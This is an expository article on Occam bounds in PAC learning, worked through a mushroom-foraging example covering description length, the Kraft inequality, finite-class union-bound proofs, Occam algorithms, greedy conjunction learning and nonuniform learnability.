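# How many examples a shortest-description learner needs: Occam bounds in PAC learning

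## Learning from examples, and measuring a rule in bits

An Occam bound is a theorem of computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much data and computing time a machine needs to learn. It applies to a learner that returns the shortest rule that fits its labelled data, and it gives a number of examples after which the learner will probably predict well on new cases. This number grows with the length of the true rule, measured in bits, and does not depend on how many other rules the learner could have expressed. This is surprising at first, because a learner with billions of rules to choose from has billions of chances to pick a bad one that happens to fit.

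Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, treated learning as finding a program that recognises a concept almost without error, using randomly drawn examples and a feasible number of steps. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987) showed in *Occam's razor* that any fast method for finding a hypothesis that agrees with the examples and has nearly the shortest description length yields a learner in Valiant's sense.

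### The learning problem

Suppose a forager wants to tell edible mushrooms from inedible ones. She describes each mushroom in her basket by the answers to twenty yes/no questions, such as whether it has gills, grows on wood or smells of almonds, and an expert tells her whether it is edible. In this forest, a mushroom is edible exactly when it has gills, grows on wood and does not smell of almonds. Logicians call such a rule, in which every condition must hold, a conjunction. The forager doesn't know the rule, or that the other seventeen questions are irrelevant.

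The twenty answers are the *input*, the expert's verdict is the *label*, and together they make one *example*. The hidden rule is the *target*, and the rule the forager ends up with is her *hypothesis*. Twenty yes/no answers allow 2^20 = 1,048,576 different inputs, so she will never see most of them.

Every input comes independently from one fixed probability distribution. She does not know this distribution, and it can have any shape. Three kinds of mushroom might make up nearly the whole forest, or thousands might be equally common. The *error* of a hypothesis is the probability that it mislabels a fresh input from the same distribution. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, set up the same problem with a newcomer to an island who has to judge papayas by colour and softness.

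Because error is measured on the same distribution that supplies the examples, a hypothesis can be wrong about every mushroom that never grows in this forest and still have zero error. Any guarantee also applies only to this forest. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, illustrates this limit with an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat on the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest.

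### Why the promise has two tolerances

No finite basket of mushrooms can guarantee the forager a perfect rule. Suppose some combination of answers turns up once in 10,000 mushrooms. About 95% of baskets of 500 won't contain it, and those baskets give no direct evidence of how to label it. So the guarantee has to allow some error, up to an amount called epsilon.

A learner still can't guarantee a small error every time, because the basket is a random sample and may be unrepresentative. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David imagine an island where 70% of the papayas are tasty and a visitor who happens to taste only bad ones. With five papayas, this happens about once in 400 visits, and the visitor may well conclude that all papayas taste bad, a rule with 70% error. Tasting more papayas makes this rarer but never impossible. The second tolerance, delta, is the probability of an error above epsilon.

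Under a *PAC guarantee*, therefore, the error is at most epsilon with probability at least 1 - delta. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where delta quantifies "probably" and epsilon quantifies "approximately". Delta bounds the probability of drawing a training basket that leads to a rule with error above epsilon, and the error is the probability that the rule mislabels a single fresh mushroom. With epsilon = 0.05 and delta = 0.01, at least 99 baskets in 100 lead to a rule that mislabels at most one mushroom in twenty. Valiant used a single parameter for both and remarked that two would be more precise; later writers separated them.

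The *sample complexity* of a learning problem is the smallest number of examples, m, with which a learner can meet the PAC guarantee for a given epsilon and delta. The guarantee must hold for every distribution of examples.

### Fitting the data is not enough

A hypothesis is *consistent* if it labels every training example correctly. A consistent conjunction is easy to find. Servedio describes a method that goes back to Valiant's paper. Start with the conjunction of all forty possible conditions (gills and no gills, wood and no wood, and so on), which no mushroom can satisfy, then go through the edible mushrooms and strike out every condition that one of them violates. An edible mushroom with gills, for example, strikes out "no gills". Every edible mushroom meets the three true conditions, so these are never struck out, and the final conjunction can't accept an inedible mushroom. It also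 accepts all the edible ones in the basket, so it is consistent. It's usually not short, though, because it keeps any irrelevant condition that all the edible mushrooms in the basket happened to share.

A hypothesis can be consistent with every training example and still predict badly. The forager could record her basket in a table and call everything outside it inedible. This hypothesis would be consistent by construction. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a case with a continuous range of inputs where such a table makes no mistakes in training but has an error of one half on new examples, no better than a coin toss.

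The table is much longer than the three-condition rule. The textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, by Kearns and Vazirani, counts n + 1 bits per example for a table when the input has n bits. For 500 mushrooms, the table takes 10,500 bits to reproduce 500 one-bit labels. The true rule reproduces the same labels in a couple of dozen bits, as the next part shows. The Occam bound gives a stronger guarantee for the shorter rule.

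A problem is *realizable* if some hypothesis available to the learner has zero error. The forager's problem is realizable as long as she considers all conjunctions, because the target is one of them. It would not be realizable if two mushrooms with the same twenty answers could differ in edibility, or if no conjunction could express the true rule. The *agnostic* setting does not assume realizability, so the learner's goal is instead to get its error within epsilon of that of the best hypothesis available to it. Everything below assumes realizability unless stated otherwise.

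### Description languages

A *description language* is a fixed way of writing hypotheses as strings of bits, called codewords. The *description length* |h| of a hypothesis h is the number of bits in its shortest codeword.

The simplest language for the forager is a numbered list of rules. A conjunction can require a yes to each question, require a no, or ignore it, so twenty questions give 3^20 conjunctions, about 3.5 billion. The rule that accepts nothing adds one more. Since 2^32 is about 4.3 billion, a 32-bit number can identify any of them, and every rule has the same description length.

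Another language encodes a rule as a list of its conditions. Five bits give the number of conditions, from 0 to 20, and each condition then takes five bits to name its question and one bit for yes or no. The target has three conditions, so it takes 5 + 3 × 6 = 23 bits, and a conjunction that uses all twenty questions takes 125. A rule can have several codewords because its conditions can be listed in any order, but all of its codewords have the same length.

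So a rule has a description length only relative to a language. The idea also applies well beyond conjunctions, and even a neural network can be treated as a very long codeword. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that a model stored with b bits per parameter has a description length proportional to b times the number of parameters.

No language can make every rule short. There are 2^k strings of k bits, so at most 2^k hypotheses can have a codeword of length k. For 23 bits that is about 8.4 million, while there are 2^1,048,576 ways to label the 1,048,576 possible mushrooms. Almost all of those labellings have no description much shorter than a full list of the million labels, whatever language the forager picks. The proof will use the scarcity of short rules, because with so few of them, it is unlikely that any bad one fits the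 data by luck.

### Prefix codes and the Kraft inequality

Counting the strings of one length is easy. To handle rules of all lengths at once, the theory asks for a little more discipline in the language. A *prefix code* is a code in which no codeword is the beginning of another. Here is one with four codewords:

| Rule | Codeword | Length | 2^(-length) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 1/4 |
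| C | 110 | 3 | 1/8 |
| D | 111 | 3 | 1/8 |

A reader working from the left can split the stream 110010 in only one way, into 110, 0 and 10, which stand for C, A and B. The code needs no commas because a codeword ends as soon as it matches an entry in the table. The forager's second language has the same property, because its first five bits determine how many bits follow.

The last column adds up to 1, and the *Kraft inequality* states that this sum can never be larger for a prefix code. Shalev-Shwartz proves it with a coin in the lecture slides *Introduction to Machine Learning*. Suppose we toss a fair coin repeatedly, writing 0 for heads and 1 for tails, and stop as soon as the sequence so far is a codeword. The chance of stopping at a particular codeword of length L is 2^(-L), because all L tosses must match it and, in a prefix code, no shorter codeword can have stopped us earlier. Each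 run can stop at only one codeword, so these chances sum to at most 1.

A one-bit codeword contributes a half to the sum in the inequality, and a ten-bit codeword about a thousandth. The sum for the code in the table is already 1, the maximum, so a fifth rule could get a codeword only if one of the existing codewords became longer. The inequality still allows infinitely many rules, because the contributions of the codewords 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on sum to 1. This later allows the theorem to cover all programs.

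The budget also gives a tighter bound on the number of short rules. Each codeword of length k or less uses at least 2^(-k) of the budget, so a prefix code has at most 2^k of them. Without the prefix condition, the bound is about twice as large. *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks* (2021) uses plain bit strings, of which 2^(k+1) - 1 have length up to k. The difference is equivalent to one bit of description length, so the choice of convention hardly affects sample sizes.

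### From a code to a prior and back

The numbers 2^(-|h|) are non-negative and sum to at most 1, so they can serve as weights on the hypotheses. Such a set of weights, fixed before the data arrive, is a *prior*. The code in the table gives rule A a weight of 1/2 and rule D a weight of 1/8.

Conversely, weights can be turned into a code. Suppose the forager starts with a hunch about four candidate rules and gives them weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A rule of weight w should get a codeword of length log2(1/w), so the lengths would be 1.32, 1.74, 2.32 and 3.32 bits. Codewords come in whole bits, so she rounds up to 2, 2, 3 and 4. The Kraft sum for these lengths is 0.6875, which is below the limit of 1. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) states both the Kraft inequality and its converse, that whenever a set of lengths satisfies the inequality, some prefix code has exactly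 those lengths. Here, 00, 01, 100 and 1010 form such a code. Rounding adds less than one bit per rule, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls the resulting code "optimal up to one bit".

So a rule with a short description is the same thing as a rule that got a large weight in advance. The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where the weights express degrees of belief, but the guarantee does not require them to be beliefs, let alone correct ones. It also holds for a target with a tiny weight, though the forager then needs more examples. She must, however, choose the code before she looks in the basket. Otherwise she could assign the one-bit codeword to her 10,500-bit table, and description length would mean nothing.

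### The bound

The *shortest-description learner* returns a shortest hypothesis consistent with the data and settles ties by some fixed rule. Yang and colleagues call it the MDL learner, for "minimum description length". In the realizable setting the target is itself consistent, so the learner's output is never longer than the target. If the target has a description of k bits in a prefix code, then the learner has error at most epsilon, with probability at least 1 - delta, as soon as the number of examples satisfies

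m ≥ (k ln 2 + ln(1/delta)) / epsilon.

The factor ln 2 only converts bits into natural logarithms. For the forager's 23-bit target, with epsilon = 0.05 and delta = 0.01, the formula gives 411 mushrooms, compared with more than a million possible inputs. The next section begins the proof with a finite list of rules.

Both terms in the numerator are divided by epsilon, which short statements of the result often leave out. Servedio gives the full formula for finite classes, then summarizes the number of samples as "proportional to the description length". That is true for a fixed epsilon and delta, but it omits how quickly the requirement grows as epsilon shrinks. At epsilon = 0.01 the forager needs 2,055 mushrooms instead of 411. Dividing only the first term by epsilon is also a mistake, and in the original case would give 324 mushrooms, almost ninety too few for the formula. The confidence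 term needs the division because the risk is that the forager never draws a mushroom that exposes a bad rule, and if a rule errs on one mushroom in twenty, only about one draw in twenty will expose it. Greater confidence still requires fewer extra mushrooms than greater accuracy, since delta is inside a logarithm. With epsilon back at 0.05, cutting delta from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the requirement from 411 mushrooms to 596.

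## The counting argument for a finite list of rules

The simplest version of the bound applies to a learner who picks from a finite list, such as the forager's 3.5 billion conjunctions. Write |H| for the number of rules on the list, and suppose that the target is one of them. Then, with probability at least 1 - delta, every consistent rule on the list has error at most epsilon as soon as

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/delta)) / epsilon.

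Ngo (2011), in *Sample complexity for finite hypothesis classes*, calls this result Valiant's theorem, while Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, cite their own 1987 paper and earlier work by Vapnik for it. The proof is short enough to give in full.

### One bad rule

A rule is *bad* if its error is above epsilon. For example, the rule "edible if it has gills and grows on wood" leaves out the condition about almonds, so it disagrees with the target only about mushrooms that have gills, grow on wood and smell of almonds. Ngo calls such a set of inputs the disagreement region. The rule's error is the probability that a random mushroom is in this region. If 6% of the mushrooms in the forest are, and epsilon is 0.05, the rule is bad.

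The expert's label on any mushroom from the region contradicts the rule, so the rule stays consistent only if every mushroom in the basket falls outside the region. Each mushroom does so with probability 0.94, so m independent mushrooms all do with probability 0.94^m. Any bad rule, whatever its region, stays consistent with m examples with probability below (1 - epsilon)^m. With epsilon = 0.05, this bound is 0.6% after 100 mushrooms and about 1 in 28,500 after 200.

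### Every bad rule at once

If the forager had written down one rule before going into the forest, the proof could stop here. But she searches the whole list for a rule that fits, and with so many candidates, some bad ones may fit by luck. If nearly all the conjunctions had an error of just over 5%, we would expect about 20 million of them to still be consistent with the examples after 100 mushrooms.

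The union bound deals with this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, and the list holds at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any bad rule survives is at most

|H| × (1 - epsilon)^m.

The bound holds even though the rules don't survive or fail independently. "Gills and wood" and "gills, wood and a brown cap" agree about most mushrooms, so many of the mushrooms that rule out one will also rule out the other. The sum then double-counts the samples that both rules survive, which can make the bound too high but never too low.

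It remains to solve for m. For every epsilon, 1 - epsilon is at most e^(-epsilon), so it is enough to have

|H| × e^(-epsilon × m) ≤ delta.

Taking logarithms gives ln|H| - epsilon × m ≤ ln(delta), and rearranging gives the formula.

Once no bad rule is consistent, any consistent rule the forager returns is good. This argument doesn't use simplicity, so the guarantee holds for the shortest-description learner and for the elimination method from the previous section, which returns the consistent conjunction with the most conditions.

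### Twenty questions, 532 mushrooms

For conjunctions over twenty questions, ln|H| is 20 × ln 3 = 21.97. With delta = 0.01, the confidence term is ln 100 = 4.61. The sum is 26.58, and dividing by epsilon = 0.05 gives 531.5, so 532 mushrooms are enough. (If the basket contains no edible mushroom at all, the elimination method returns the rule that accepts nothing. Adding this rule to the list leaves the answer at 532.)

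With no mushrooms in the basket, the union bound is 3.5 billion, which is useless as a bound on a probability. Each mushroom multiplies it by 0.95, and it first drops below 1 at the 429th. Another 90 bring it down to 1%, for a total of 519. The remaining 13 come from replacing 1 - epsilon with e^(-epsilon), which makes the formula easier to read. Most of the mushrooms are therefore needed because of the size of the list, and far fewer because of the confidence required.

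| Setting | Rules on the list | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 20 questions, epsilon = 0.05, delta = 0.01 | 3.5 billion | 532 |
| 40 questions | 12 billion billion | 971 |
| epsilon = 0.025 | 3.5 billion | 1,064 |
| delta = 0.0001 | 3.5 billion | 624 |

Doubling the number of questions squares the number of rules, but this adds only another 21.97 to the numerator, which means 439 more mushrooms. Halving epsilon doubles the total number of mushrooms needed. Squaring delta, from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand, doubles only the confidence term and adds 92 mushrooms.

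Ngo also solves the formula for the error, which is at most ln(|H|/delta)/m with probability at least 1 - delta. A forager with 1,000 mushrooms gets a bound of 2.7%. With only 20 mushrooms, the bound is 133%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

Specifying one of 3^20 rules takes log2(3^20) = 31.7 bits, so this is the bound from the previous section with k = 31.7 for every rule. The language that lists a rule's conditions described the target in 23 bits, so the learner needed 411 mushrooms. The proof above can't give that number because it treats all the rules alike.

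### Where the proof uses each premise

We can multiply probabilities to get (1 - epsilon)^m because the examples are independent. Mushrooms often grow in clumps, so suppose the forager takes ten near-identical ones from each clump she finds. A basket of 530 then holds only 53 independent draws. A rule with 5% error has a 6.6% chance of surviving those, but would survive 530 independent draws less than once in 600 billion baskets. Putting m = 53 into the error formula guarantees an error of at most about 50%, instead of 5%. Some kinds of dependence are manageable. The bibliographic notes to Kearns and Vazirani's *Occam's Razor* point to work by Aldous and Vazirani on examples that obey a Markovian constraint, which means roughly that each example depends on earlier ones only through the one just before it.

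The list must not depend on the examples. The proof first considers a fixed rule and a random basket, then uses the union bound to add the probabilities for a fixed number of such rules. If the forager composes her rule after looking in the basket, neither step holds. For example, a table of every mushroom in the basket is consistent with probability 1, however large its error.

She could repair the argument by putting every possible table on the list in advance, but the list would then have 2^1,048,576 entries, one for each way to label the possible mushrooms. For a list that long, the formula requires 14.5 million examples, almost fourteen for each possible input. *Overview of the Probably Approximately Correct (PAC) Learning Framework* (Haussler, 2017) describes this as the extreme case of a general trade-off. A longer list can make a consistent rule easier to find, but requires more examples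 to ensure that the rule is accurate. When every labelling is on the list, finding a consistent one is trivial, but the sample has to be about as large as the input space.

The third premise, that some rule on the list is consistent, ensures that the learner has a rule to return, but the union bound doesn't need it. Suppose the best conjunction available had an error of 3%. It would be consistent with all 532 mushrooms in only about one in ten million baskets, so the forager would almost always end up with no consistent rule. The theorem would still be true, but it would tell her nothing, because it only bounds the error of consistent rules. A single wrong label in the basket can also leave her without a consistent rule by eliminating the target. With correct labels, having the target on the list is sufficient for the third premise, but not necessary. Kearns and Vazirani's version in *Occam's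 Razor* allows targets and hypotheses to come from different classes, as long as the learner always finds a consistent hypothesis.

Finally, the guarantee holds only if the forager applies her rule in the forest where she learned it. The proof uses epsilon both for the probability that a training example exposes a bad rule and for the rule's later error. These are the same number only if the training mushrooms and the later ones come from the same distribution. Suppose gilled mushrooms that grow on wood and smell of almonds make up 0.1% of the mushrooms in the home forest and 30% in another. The rule without the almond condition counts as good at home, and 532 examples may well not reveal its flaw, but in the other forest it mislabels 30% of the mushrooms.

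The proof holds for a distribution of any shape, which makes the theorem very general. It also sets no limit on the learner's running time. This is a gap, because searching 3.5 billion rules one by one is slow, and searching all rules of a few hundred bits is infeasible.

### A short rule will do if the shortest is too hard to find

If the list H consists of all rules of at most k bits in a prefix code, then ln|H| is at most k ln 2, because a prefix code has at most 2^k codewords of k bits or fewer. A learner that always returned a shortest consistent rule could use this bound directly, but finding such a rule is often computationally hard.

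The theorem in the 1987 paper *Occam's Razor* avoids this difficulty because it requires only a "nearly minimum" consistent hypothesis. The same four authors later explained, in their paper on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, that a learner may "settle for simpler rather than simplest hypotheses". The hypothesis does need to be much shorter than the data.

Kearns and Vazirani make this exact in *Occam's Razor*. Let n be the number of bits in an input, and let size(c) be the length of the shortest description of the target c. Fix two constants, alpha ≥ 0 and beta with 0 ≤ beta < 1. A learner is an *(alpha, beta)-Occam algorithm* if, for any m examples labelled by c, it returns a hypothesis h that is consistent with them and satisfies

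|h| ≤ (n × size(c))^alpha × m^beta.

The first factor lets the hypothesis h be longer when the inputs or the target are longer. It's generous, because alpha can be any constant. The second factor lets h grow with the number of examples, m, but more slowly than m does. The labels of m examples take up m bits. If beta is 0.5, going from a hundred examples to a million makes the labels 10,000 times as long but the limit on h only 100 times as long. For large m, therefore, h is shorter than the labels, and it is a compressed version of them because anyone who has the inputs and h can recompute them.

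This definition must hold for every set of examples, however they were produced, and it involves no probability distribution or error. The theorem connects it to prediction by showing that an Occam algorithm meets the PAC guarantee when the examples are drawn independently from one distribution.

The proof is the finite-list theorem with one complication. Write B for (n × size(c))^alpha. Given m examples, the algorithm can return only hypotheses of at most B × m^beta bits, and there are at most 2^(B × m^beta) of those. This list depends on the number of examples but not on which examples the learner draws, so the union bound applies. The finite-list theorem then requires

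m ≥ (B × m^beta × ln 2 + ln(1/delta)) / epsilon.

Now m appears on both sides, because more examples permit longer hypotheses, and longer hypotheses require more examples. It is enough for each of the two terms on the right to be at most m/2. For the confidence term, this means m ≥ (2/epsilon) × ln(1/delta). For the length term, it means m ≥ (2 ln 2 × B/epsilon) × m^beta. Dividing by m^beta leaves m^(1 - beta) on the left, and taking the root gives

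m ≥ (2 ln 2 × B / epsilon)^(1/(1 - beta)).

The larger of the two requirements is a sufficient sample size. Kearns and Vazirani do not specify the constant. *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, by Li, Tromp and Vitányi, gives the constants above, with alpha and beta swapped. If the algorithm runs in polynomial time, so does the whole procedure, since the number of examples is also polynomial. The learner can run without being given size(c), but it needs an upper bound on size(c) to determine when it has enough examples. Board and Pitt proved a partial converse, from learning to compression, which Keinath-Esmail (2023) extends in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*.

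### What happens as beta approaches 1

The exponent 1/(1 - beta) makes the required number of examples rise steeply with beta. If B = 100 bits and epsilon = 0.05, the quantity in brackets is about 2,773. This is the number of examples required when beta = 0. The requirement rises to 7.7 million at beta = 0.5, 59 trillion at beta = 0.75, and about 2.7 × 10^34 at beta = 0.9.

Each new example multiplies the probability that a bad rule survives by at most 1 - epsilon, so the logarithm of that probability falls at least in proportion to m. The logarithm of the number of possible hypotheses grows in proportion to m^beta. For any beta below 1, the fall eventually exceeds the growth, but if beta is close to 1, this takes an extremely large number of examples.

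At beta = 1, the hypothesis length grows at the same rate as the number of examples, so more examples no longer drive the error bound toward zero. For example, if a learner always compresses the labels to half their length, it returns m/2 bits for m examples. The error formula then gives (m/2 × ln 2 + ln(1/delta))/m, which falls toward 35% as m grows. If the hypothesis is as long as the labels themselves, the bound approaches 69%, which is worse than a coin toss. To reach an error of 5% at a fixed rate of compression, the learner would have to use less than 0.072 bits per label, or about one bit for every fourteen labels.

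The lookup table takes n + 1 bits per example, so its length is proportional to m and eventually exceeds any allowance proportional to m^beta with beta below 1, though not necessarily at once. For the forager, n × size(c) is 20 × 23 = 460. With alpha = 1 and beta = 0.5, the definition allows 460 × √m bits, and the table takes 21 × m. At 400 mushrooms the table is within the allowance, with 8,400 bits against 9,200. By 500 it is over, with 10,500 against 10,286. Being within the allowance for small baskets doesn't matter, because for these values the theorem promises 5% error only from 163 million examples onwards, and an Occam algorithm has to stay within the allowance up to that number. Twenty questions can't distinguish that many mushrooms, so the definition also has to hold for every n, with the same alpha and beta.

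### Conjunctions with few relevant conditions

The forager's rule has only three conditions, but the elimination method needs more examples as she asks more questions. With 1,000 questions about each mushroom, the finite-list theorem requires 22,065 examples, even though 997 of the questions are irrelevant. Haussler (1986), in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, looked for a learner that needs fewer examples when the target rule is short.

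An obvious learner to try returns a consistent conjunction with the fewest conditions. The target has three conditions, so this learner never returns more than three. Haussler proved that finding the shortest consistent conjunction is NP-hard, so no fast method exists for it unless a large family of hard problems all have fast methods. He therefore used an approximation, and Kearns and Vazirani present a version of it for yes/no questions.

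It begins with the elimination method, which leaves the forager with a list of conditions: all those in the target, and some that are there by accident. Dropping conditions from this list can never make the rule reject an edible mushroom that it accepted before. It could, however, make the rule accept an inedible one, so she has to keep enough conditions to exclude every inedible mushroom in the basket. Suppose there are ten of these, and five conditions are left:

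| Condition | Inedible mushrooms that violate it |
|---|---|
| has gills | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| grows on wood | 5, 6, 7 |
| does not smell of almonds | 8, 9, 10 |
| has a brown cap | 1, 2, 5, 6, 8 |
| has a smooth stem | 2, 9 |

Finding the fewest conditions that together exclude all ten mushrooms is an instance of the *set cover* problem. The greedy method repeatedly takes the condition that excludes the most remaining mushrooms. It first takes the brown cap, which excludes five and leaves mushrooms 3, 4, 7, 9 and 10. Gills excludes two of these, the almond condition excludes another two, and growing on wood excludes the last. The result no longer includes the smooth stem, but it has four conditions, one of them irrelevant, where three would have been enough.

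The greedy method can't do much worse than this. Suppose the target has r conditions. Together they exclude every inedible mushroom, so at each step at least one of them excludes at least a fraction 1/r of those left. The greedy choice excludes at least as many. After i steps, at most m × (1 - 1/r)^i inedible mushrooms remain, which is less than m × e^(-i/r). Once i reaches r × ln m, fewer than one remains, which means none do. So the method returns at most r × ln m conditions, rounded up.

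The length of the hypothesis therefore grows with the logarithm of m, more slowly than any power m^beta, and the finite-list theorem gives a good sample size. With 1,000 questions there are 2,000 possible conditions. There are at most 2,000^25 conjunctions of up to 25 conditions, since a shorter one can repeat a condition to reach 25. The theorem then gives a sample size of (25 × ln 2,000 + ln 100)/0.05, which is 3,893 examples. For that many examples, 3 × ln m is 24.8, so 25 conditions are enough. The next table shows the same calculation for other numbers of questions, always with three relevant conditions, epsilon = 0.05 and delta = 0.01.

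| Questions | Elimination | Greedy | Fewest conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 532 | 532 | 314 |
| 1,000 | 22,065 | 3,893 | 549 |
| 1,000,000 | 22 million | 7,927 | 963 |

At twenty questions, the greedy method has no advantage. Its limit for 532 mushrooms is 19 conditions, which excludes hardly any of the 3.5 billion conjunctions, so the best guarantee is the one that holds for every consistent learner. As the number of questions grows, elimination needs proportionally more examples, while the greedy method's requirement grows roughly with the logarithm of that number. The last column shows how much the forager gives up by settling for an approximation, which is a factor of seven or eight in the two lower rows. Its first entry is below the 411 of the previous section because the language used there uses five bits for the number of conditions and rounds the length of each condition up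 to six bits. Haussler derives his sample sizes from the VC dimension, a different measure of the size of a class. His constants are larger, but he finds the same pattern.

Manfred Warmuth, who co-wrote the 1987 paper, suggested stopping the greedy method once the rule accepts fewer than epsilon × m/2 inedible mushrooms. The rule then has at most r × ln(2/epsilon) conditions, rounded up, a limit that no longer depends on m. For the forager, the limit drops from 25 to 12. But the rule may now get a few examples wrong, and a bad rule is more likely to get nearly all the examples right than all of them, so Kearns and Vazirani replace (1 - epsilon)^m with the weaker bound e^(-epsilon × m/16). With 1,000 questions, the factor of 16 raises the requirement to about 30,700 examples, more than plain elimination needs. The modified method's formula has a better form, but its larger constant outweighs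 that improvement at this scale.

The greedy method isn't the better choice for every target, either. Li and colleagues point out that elimination has an advantage when the target is long, which the count of 3^n conjunctions doesn't show. Elimination never strikes out a condition of the target. If the target has r conditions, the output can therefore vary only in the other n - r questions, and for each of these it may require yes, require no, or ignore the question. That makes 3^(n - r) possible outputs, plus the rule that accepts nothing. The forager doesn't know which rules are on this shorter list, because she doesn't know the target. The union bound still applies, because it requires only that the list not depend on the examples, and the target was fixed before she filled her basket.

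For her own three-condition target, the shorter list reduces the number of examples needed only from 532 to 466. Li and colleagues consider a target that involves all but √n of the n questions, such as 9,900 of 10,000. For that target, the count of all conjunctions gives 219,815 examples, and the shorter list gives 2,290. The greedy method doesn't help here, because its limit of r × ln m conditions is far above 10,000. They estimate that elimination is the sensible choice when the target has more than about n/log n conditions, as most conjunctions do if all are equally likely.

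## From a finite list to all programs

The finite-list theorem covers the forager's 3.5 billion conjunctions, but it doesn't work for a learner that may return any program. There are infinitely many programs, so ln|H| and the sample size are both infinite. This happens because the union bound allows every bad rule the same chance of survival, (1 - epsilon)^m, and adds these chances together. Over an infinite list the sum is infinite, however many examples the learner has.

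### Unequal shares of the failure probability

The finite proof divides delta equally among the |H| rules, so each gets a share of delta/|H|. The forager needs enough mushrooms to push every bad rule's chance of survival below its share. The shares can't be equal if the list is infinite, but they can shrink as the rules get longer. Suppose rule h gets the share delta × 2^(-|h|). In a prefix code, the numbers 2^(-|h|) sum to at most 1 by the Kraft inequality, so the shares sum to at most delta.

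A long rule now has a tiny share, and its chance of surviving m examples may well be larger than that. So the proof gives up the single cut-off epsilon and lets long rules have a larger error before they count as bad. As in the finite proof, a rule with error p stays consistent with m examples with probability at most e^(-p × m). Setting this equal to the rule's share,

e^(-p × m) = delta × 2^(-|h|),

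and solving for p gives the rule's own threshold:

p = (|h| ln 2 + ln(1/delta)) / m.

A rule whose error is above its threshold survives with probability below its share. By the union bound, the probability that any such rule survives is at most the sum of the shares, which is at most delta. Therefore, with probability at least 1 - delta, every consistent hypothesis h has error at most

(|h| ln 2 + ln(1/delta)) / m.

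Yang and colleagues prove the bound this way, and Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, uses the same step for rules that make some training errors. With 411 mushrooms and delta = 0.01, the forager's language of conditions gives these values:

| Conditions in the rule | Length in bits | Share of the failure probability | Error at most, if the rule fits |
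|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 in 3,200 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 23 | 1 in 840 million | 5.0% |
| 8 | 53 | 1 in 9 × 10^17 | 10.1% |
| 20 | 125 | 1 in 4 × 10^39 | 22.2% |

If the forager had named one rule before going into the forest, that rule could have had the whole of delta, and the bound would be ln(100)/411, or 1.1%. Picking her rule after seeing the mushrooms adds |h| ln 2 to the numerator. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call the choice of a description language "a weak form of committing to a hypothesis", because it divides delta among many rules instead of giving it all to one.

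The shares in the proof can come from any prior, not just a code. A rule of weight w then has the bound (ln(1/w) + ln(1/delta))/m, and equal weights of 1/|H| give the finite-list theorem. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to programs as the prior. If the model gives the right program a probability of one in a billion, 507 examples are enough for epsilon = 0.05 and delta = 0.01.

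### Before the data and after the data

Once the forager has a rule that fits her basket, she can compute the bound from the rule's length. This after-data form needs only m, delta and |h|, all of which she knows, so she doesn't need to know the target's length. It holds for any consistent rule, whichever method found it. Langford describes this as a way for a learner to convince a verifier that learning has occurred. The learner commits to the weights before the examples arrive and names a rule afterwards. The verifier then computes the bound from that rule's weight and its record on the examples.

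To decide how many mushrooms to collect, the forager needs the before-data form, which uses the length of the target, because the rule that the after-data form measures doesn't exist yet. The shortest-description learner never returns anything longer than a target of k bits, so its error is at most (k ln 2 + ln(1/delta))/m, and setting this to epsilon gives the sample size stated at the beginning. This guarantee holds only for the shortest-description learner. The elimination method may return a rule much longer than the target, and then the after-data form gives a weaker bound.

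Both forms hold for the same baskets, so using both doesn't use up any more of delta, but they can give different error bounds. Suppose the forager plans for a 23-bit target and collects 411 mushrooms, and the shortest rule that fits is "gills and wood", with 17 bits. The planned error bound was 5%, and the after-data form lowers it to 4.0%. The rule is still not the target. The result means only that mushrooms with gills that grow on wood and smell of almonds are probably rare.

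### No single sample size for every target

The forager can't use the before-data form to choose a sample size unless she knows the target's length k, or at least an upper limit on it. For a fixed finite list, one number of examples is enough for every target on the list, but for all programs the required number grows with k, which has no upper limit.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call this weaker property *nonuniform learnability*. A class has it if a single learner can match any hypothesis h in the class to within epsilon, with probability at least 1 - delta, once m exceeds a number that may depend on h, epsilon and delta. In agnostic PAC learning, this number may not depend on h. Under both definitions, the guarantee must hold for every distribution. They prove that a class is nonuniformly learnable exactly when it is a union of countably many agnostically PAC learnable classes. The programs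 that always halt form such a union, with one finite class for each length.

This resolves a puzzle that Shalev-Shwartz gives his students. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The class of all Python programs has infinite VC dimension, because a program can contain a lookup table of any size. By a standard theorem, no learner can PAC-learn a class of infinite VC dimension, yet the shortest-description learner seems to learn this one.

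To see why both statements are true, suppose 1,000 examples were enough for every target. Take 2,000 equally likely inputs and toss a coin to decide the label of each. Some program produces exactly these labels. The learner sees at most 1,000 of the inputs, and its guesses about the rest are wrong half the time on average, so its average error is at least 25%. With epsilon = 0.05 and delta = 0.01, a PAC guarantee would allow an average error of at most 6%. So 1,000 examples aren't enough for at least one of these targets. The same argument works for any other fixed number. This result doesn't contradict the Occam bound, since most of these targets take about 2,000 bits to describe, and for 2,000 bits the formula gives 27,818 examples.

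The argument needs infinitely many inputs. With twenty questions there are only about a million, and the 14.5 million examples from the previous section are enough for every possible target. When there are infinitely many inputs, there are more ways to label them than there are programs, so almost all labellings have no program and the bound doesn't apply to them. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that no learner can nonuniformly learn the class of all labellings.

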